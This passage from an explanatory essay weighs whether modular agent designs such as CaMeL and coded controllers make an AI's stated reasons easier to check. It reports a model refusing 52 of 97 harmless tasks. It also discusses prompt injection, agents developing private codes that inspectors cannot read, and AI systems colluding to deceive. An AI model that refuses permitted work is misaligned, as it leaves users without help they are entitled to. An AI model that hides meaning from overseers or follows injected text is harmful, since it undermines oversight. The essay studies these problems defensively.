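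The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss indirect influences. For instance, when an untrusted value decides whether the program changes another value, the interpreter may label the result as trusted. The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. If one agent pastes text from an email into its request to another, the second agent's planner reads that text as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by making agents send instructions and data separately, so that the planner never sees the data.

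### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on two sets of tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. One set has 112 tasks that involve managing industrial equipment, and the other has 97 tasks involving email, banking, messaging and travel. The table gives the share of tasks completed without CaMeL and with each agent running it, before the fix for messages between agents.

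| | Industrial, without | Industrial, with | Office and travel, without | Office and travel, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The fix lowered success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Claude Fable 5's office scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, although they were harmless. On the other 45, it scored 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

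Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in more capable models. GPT-5.5 fits this trend well, but Fable 5 lost 21 points on the industrial tasks, more than the much older GPT-4.1. Better models may not eliminate these losses, since most failures came from settling the plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the planner could no longer add one. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued unchanged.

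An earlier comparison used AgentDojo, the single-agent test from which Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted their office tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 83.0% of AgentDojo tasks without protection and 53.6% with CaMeL. The second figure is CaMeL's published result rather than a new run, so the two may not be strictly comparable. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

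The loss in performance is larger when the planner has more possibilities to cover. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for screens it will never see, such as a page with an unexpected cookie banner. Its programs contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working in the usual way.

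Someone also has to write the policies. Willison, who proposed the underlying split between two models in 2023, welcomes the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) but worries about this burden. CaMeL can ask the user when a policy doesn't settle a case, but people who receive too many requests may start approving them without thinking.

### What a controller's log establishes

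A controller can record each step it considers. For a deleted invoice, the log might read:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The model proposes deleting invoice 1182 and cites its payment date, 2 June 2018. |
| 14:02:10 | The controller finds the same date in the database, applies the seven-year rule and approves. |
| 14:02:11 | The file system confirms the deletion. |

The controller's record establishes what the agent did, in what order and under which rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a single record that combines the controller's decision with reports from the systems that enforce it, so that an investigator doesn't have to piece together separate logs. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that separates a model's proposals from the decision to carry them out and keeps a record that people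 can replay. They say the software offers no formal guarantee of safety.

A log is much less useful if its entries mean little by themselves. "Delete invoice 1182" is clear, but an agent that uses a mouse may leave only "click at (412, 300)". Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. An investigator would need the screenshot too.

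Even a complete log doesn't establish why the model proposed a step. Kim says a reviewer can reconstruct the reason from the Structured Cognitive Loop's log, since each proposal includes a "because" field that cites stored facts. The controller can confirm that a cited temperature is in the memory and above the threshold. But the model writes this field and could cite a true fact that had no effect on its choice.

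In Kim's worked example, the model makes a proposal that a reader couldn't explain from the log. The user tells the agent what to do if two cities are both hot, if only one is, and if neither is, then adds that "otherwise" it should draw the weather for the warmer city. The first three cases cover every possibility, so the agent should never draw anything. Only Miami is hot, and the model correctly proposes booking a flight there, but it also proposes drawing Miami's weather. The controller approves the drawing as an optional extra.

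The log would accurately show the proposal and the approval, but not why the model proposed the drawing. The model might have misread "otherwise", or it might tend to use every tool the user mentions. Kim's design saves a copy of the memory in each cycle, so an investigator could rerun the model from the same state with and without the last sentence of the request to see whether that sentence prompted the drawing.

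## The argument for separation, premise by premise

A controller's log can't show why a model proposed a step, but people who favour modular systems think that such records still give better grounds for trusting what a system says about its reasons. Their case depends on six premises:

1. To trust a stated reason, people need some evidence that doesn't come from the speaker.
2. In a single-model agent, the same weights produce the reasoning, the remembered facts, the plan and the report, so agreement among them is weak evidence.
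3. In a modular system, some of the state that determines an action sits outside the model, and the component that acts reads it.
4. That state means the same to the component as it does to a human reader.
5. Little that matters to the decision bypasses that state.
6. The separation doesn't cost too much capability.

If all six premises are true, an inspector can compare the stated reason with a record that helped determine the action and that the speaker can't simply make up.

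### Premise 1: evidence from outside the speaker

When people accept someone's account of her reasons without checking it, as they often do, they usually know something else about her, such as how often her earlier accounts turned out to be right. That is also outside evidence, so the practice need not count against this premise. Morris and colleagues could tell that people described their choices fairly accurately only because they could compare each person's descriptions with a hundred of that person's choices.

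A model can also have a track record. METR's experiments contribute to one by showing that models' reasoning reliably contained the main steps when a clue was hard to use, though a track record covers only the kinds of influence that somebody has tested. An inspector can also rerun an agent without a suspicious line in its context. The first premise is therefore sound, but it doesn't favour modular systems by itself.

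### Premise 2: agreement among texts from one model

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent deleted an invoice because of its age. The agent's report says that age was the reason. It would say so 95% of the time if this were true, and 90% of the time if it were false, because age is the obvious thing to mention. Her estimate should then rise to only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%$$

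If the report wrongly gave age as the cause only 10% of the time, the same calculation would give 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why a plausible report can provide almost no evidence.

Combining several answers from the same weights can still correct some mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed results by Choi and colleagues for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 74.7% for a majority vote among five answers and 71.5% for a debate among five agents. Voting cancels mistakes that vary between attempts, but a misleading line in the context reaches every attempt and may cause errors in all five.

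The second premise also counts against many systems that developers call modular. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes Plantbot, a robot that carries a living plant. Its separate modules for seeing, hearing, reading the soil sensors, acting, talking, thinking and managing memory all use GPT-4o mini. If the thinking and talking modules produce the same reason for a movement, that is little better than one model producing it twice.

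In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler expects AI systems to collude in deception more easily if they are few, have similar histories and goals, and can communicate freely. Using many different systems with limited channels between them should make collusion harder. Components that share weights are as similar as they can be, so the checker for a model's mistakes should at least be a different model, and preferably a program.

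### Premise 3: state outside the model

Written reasoning is already state outside the model, as Levy and colleagues argue, since software stores it and later forward passes read it. A single-model agent can also have a thorough external record. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that logs every model call, tool call and result. Software can add entries to this log but not change existing ones, and developers can reconstruct a whole run from it.

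The third premise therefore depends less on where the state is stored than on what reads it. If a program compares a payment date with a seven-year limit, anyone can work out from the code how the date affected the result, but no one can tell from a log whether a language model used a date it received. The premise gives an inspector new information only where code acts on the state.

An external store also has to keep a record of its changes. Maruyama and colleagues built a humanoid robot, ALTER3, with about 20 modules and a shared database of text. In one module, a language model picks memories to delete, and another module rewrites the instructions of key modules. Unless software keeps the old versions, someone who inspects the database later may not find what the modules had read when they acted.

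In 2023 Seth Herd, who had spent about two decades studying how the brain directs its own thinking, made an optimistic case for "language model cognitive architectures", his term for agents whose external state is mostly English. These agents run a language model in a loop with tools, a searchable memory of past events, and scripted prompts that set subgoals and check progress. Developers could write the main goals in plain language, make the system compare its plans with those goals, and read the plans themselves. Herd's most practical argument was that companies would probably build such agents anyway, so making them safer in this way would take little extra work.

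Herd accepted that the text might differ from the processing behind it, and that the transcripts would soon be too long for people to read. Both problems have become more important since then. He expected scripts to do much of the planning, but current models do much of it in their own reasoning, so his case now depends heavily on whether that reasoning is faithful.

### Premise 4: private codes

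Components that learn together may start to give ordinary words private meanings. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, use a small game to explain how. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the button is right for the shape, whatever the message was.

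Let $a$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape, and $b$ the probability that the executor does what the message says. Training changes them at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose $b$ starts at 0.6, so the executor mostly understands English, but $a$ starts at 0.3. The instructor usually sends the wrong message, so the executor earns more by doing the opposite of the message. Once $b$ falls below one half, the instructor no longer gains by correcting its messages. By the end, "push red" means "push blue" to both of them, and they earn every reward. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $a + b$ starts below 1.

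They also trained a larger pair on a strategy game. The instructor chose among 500 human-written instructions, and the executor controlled the army. After learning from human games, the pair won 30.3% of its matches, and further training that rewarded only winning raised this to 65.7%. But the executor sometimes built a different unit from the one the instructor named. The meaning of "swordman" shifted the most, probably because players who instead built the slightly stronger spearman did unexpectedly well.

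Jacob and colleagues then trained one executor with three instructors, each playing under different rules, so a private meaning that helped with one instructor could hurt with another. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98. The win rate rose to 76.5%, though it fell slightly in one other version of the game.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, a 2019 paper on translation agents, also reduced this drift by tying messages to images, which kept them closer to their ordinary meaning. Limiting joint training may help too. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) compared how well a trained listener and a human understood the same messages, and found that the gap widened as more components were trained on the shared reward.

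Language models can now develop codes without any further training. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a fictional cube-shaped alien. One could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other had the instructions. In the hardest version, they could exchange only 150 characters per round. Successful teams stopped writing normal English. A team using GPT-5.4 wrote "@L12gA" to mean a gentle 12-second tone near all six faces of the cube, starting on the left.

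The agents had no reason to hide anything, and they developed such codes only when they had both the tight limit and a free channel between rounds where they could agree on conventions. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, kept to English and failed, although Llama could partly learn a code that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had invented. An inspector who could read the discussions between rounds could probably decode the messages. Developers who limit messages between components to save money should therefore keep records of those discussions, or allow enough room for plain English.

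Some designs don't use words. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys methods that let language-model agents exchange activations instead of text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a modular design in 2022 with a separate world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. Another module scores the predicted results, and the system chooses the actions with the best score. LeCun argues that machines should plan by predicting consequences and that designers could control them through the scores. But the world model's predictions are activations, so an engineer could see which one scored best without being able to read it.

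Written rules don't guarantee the right meanings either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes "reasoning shortcuts" in systems that combine neural networks with logic. Suppose a car's rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car will still stop correctly, but its log will record the wrong reason when it stops for a pedestrian. Training on correct stops won't reveal the mistake.

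The fourth premise is therefore most secure where developers train components separately and code sets what each field does. Developers can also test it by replacing one component in an exchange. When Jacob and colleagues paired their executors with an instructor trained only on human examples, the ordinary executor won 48.4% of games and the one trained with several instructors won 60.7%. A large drop in performance after such a swap suggests that the original pair relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

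A single model's reasoning could also drift away from ordinary English, and the developer couldn't check for this by replacing one module, as they could in a modular system.

### Premise 5: routes around the record

Even if the database, the rule and the controller all work correctly, they may depend on a payment date that a language model entered from a scanned invoice. If the invoice lists three instalment dates, the model's choice among them may determine whether the controller deletes the invoice, and the log won't show why the model chose that date.

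A similar problem occurs in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has a red breast, and then name the species from those predictions. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), these models often learn to encode extra information in the concept values to improve their accuracy. For example, a reader would take values of 0.91 and 0.93 for "red breast" to mean "yes", but the part of the model that names the species can treat them differently. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

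*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round each value to yes or no before the next part of the model receives it. Agents can similarly limit how much information each field can hold. A yes-or-no field carries one bit, and a date within a ten-year range carries about 12 bits, while a 200-word summary can carry well over a thousand. A model can't pass a detailed plan through a date field, but its answer in a yes-or-no field can still determine whether an invoice is deleted.

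A better reply is that separation changes what the inspector has to find out. She can check whether the date in the database matches the date on the page, instead of asking why the agent deleted the invoice. This works when the inputs are facts, but not when they are a model's judgements, such as "nobody needs this file".

This premise is also a weak point of Drexler's "open agencies", which divide a large task such as building a factory among several roles. Generative models propose plans, other models criticize them, and people choose one with the critics' help. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines, while others monitor the results. Drexler stresses that a large general model could fill any of these roles. But people can choose only from the plans they are given, so a single very capable model proposing those plans could determine much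 of the outcome.

His answer is to use several competing proposers and critics, and to reject plans that nobody can explain well. This should make bad plans less likely to succeed. People can often judge a plan on its merits without learning why a model suggested it. But this method doesn't establish the model's real reason, which matters if the plan has a flaw that none of the critics noticed.

### Premise 6: the cost in capability

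Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own ideas about thinking into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern occurred in speech recognition and computer vision, and in Go 20 years after chess. Sutton recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computing power grows. Separate modules for memory, planning and control look like another human idea of how a mind should work, and the strongest systems of 2026 are built around large general models.

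Recent experience with agents supports him. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. For example, engineers had made the harness reset the context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early near its context limit.

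Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect some loss. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that other components make from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. This guarantees an advantage only to an agent that uses its whole context well. If the context is long or full of distractions, components that filter it may do better.

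Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts, giving each system the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% over eight combinations of model and test, compared with 37.6% for a chain of agents and 38.0% for a debate. These differences are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with a chain than with a single agent on one test (66.0% to 60.0%), though Tran and Kiela found its reasoning budget hard to control.

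There are also good replies to Sutton. His examples concern performance, and a permission check doesn't determine how a model solves a problem. He also counts search among the methods that work, so his argument doesn't obviously count against a conventional planner. Lean checked Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without limiting how Claude could search for it. Anthropic has also had good results with separate planner, generator and evaluator agents in programming sessions lasting several hours. Large general models can fill the roles in a modular system, and developers can remove a module that becomes a hindrance.

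The conflict between the last two premises is harder to avoid. CaMeL's planner never receives the emails, which protects it from instructions in them but also prevents it from adding steps that the emails show are necessary. Giving a component less information lets an inspector rule out more, but it also leaves the component with less to work with.

This conflict is the best argument for keeping a single model and protecting its readable reasoning. Developers would avoid architectures that let the model compute much more without writing, and they wouldn't train the reasoning to look good. The model would keep its full context, and its reasoning could include details that no designer had made a field for, such as the clinic patient's trouble with stairs. But nothing guarantees that it will include them, and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both expect written reasoning to become harder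 to monitor. Developers can also combine the approaches, since a planner can write out its reasoning even when a program checks its steps.

### Which premises hold for which designs

The first two premises apply to every design, so the table covers only the other four.

| Design | 3. Acting component reads outside state | 4. Ordinary meaning | 5. Little bypasses it | 6. Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
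| Single model with readable reasoning | Yes, but only the model reads it | Mostly, if training preserves it | No | Little or none |
| Several prompts to one model | Yes, but only the model reads it | Mostly; very short messages are a risk | Only if each prompt gets limited information | Varies, and the system makes more calls |
| Neural components trained together | Yes, often as activations | Doubtful without a test | Doubtful | Joint training may improve results |
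| Database and coded checker | Yes, for the check | Yes, if the rule says what people meant | For whether a step was allowed, not for why the model proposed it | Small where the rules are simple |
| Conventional planner with a translated problem | Yes | Yes, if the translation is right | Yes, after the translation | Small on puzzles; unsuitable for vague tasks |
| CaMeL | Yes | Mostly | Yes for untrusted data changing the steps; no for the planner's own reasons | Small to large, depending on the model and task |

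No design satisfies all the premises for every decision. The argument is strongest for decisions that depend on a few checkable facts and a rule that people can write down, like the one about old invoices, and weakest for open-ended judgement, where a language model has to supply both the inputs and the choice.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A comparison has to separate the effect of the structure from the effect of extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests recording six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and tool calls. Researchers can credit a gain to communication between agents only if the system without communication used at least as much of the resources they chose to match. In his audit of nine studies, a multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared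 when the baseline could sample several answers.

The difference in computing can be large. For $K$ agents debating over $T$ rounds and reading each other's latest messages, he calculates that the cost in tokens equals that of

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds and $r$ = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. The fair rival to that debate is a vote among 20 answers, not a single answer.

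Equal resources would settle only the sixth premise. Sompalle's MCPBench comparison, for instance, measured quality and speed, but not whether anyone could find out why an agent had acted. To test that, researchers could build both systems from the same language model and choose tasks on which they succeed equally often. They would then:

1. Plant a possible influence, such as a false database entry or an instruction in an email, in a random half of the runs.
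2. Repeat the tasks with and without it to measure how often it changes the action.
3. Give investigators the full records from each system and a fixed amount of time, without telling them which runs contained an influence.
4. Count how often they identify a real cause, how often they blame something that had no effect, and how long they take.

The single-model agent should have complete logs and readable reasoning, because otherwise the comparison with the modular system would mostly measure differences in record-keeping. Testing a third system, with one model and a coded checker, would show how much of any advantage came from the checker alone. Some of the planted influences should be ones the modular system's designers didn't expect, since its database may have no place to record them. Researchers should also repeat the test after training both systems further on task success, because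 private codes are most likely to develop then.
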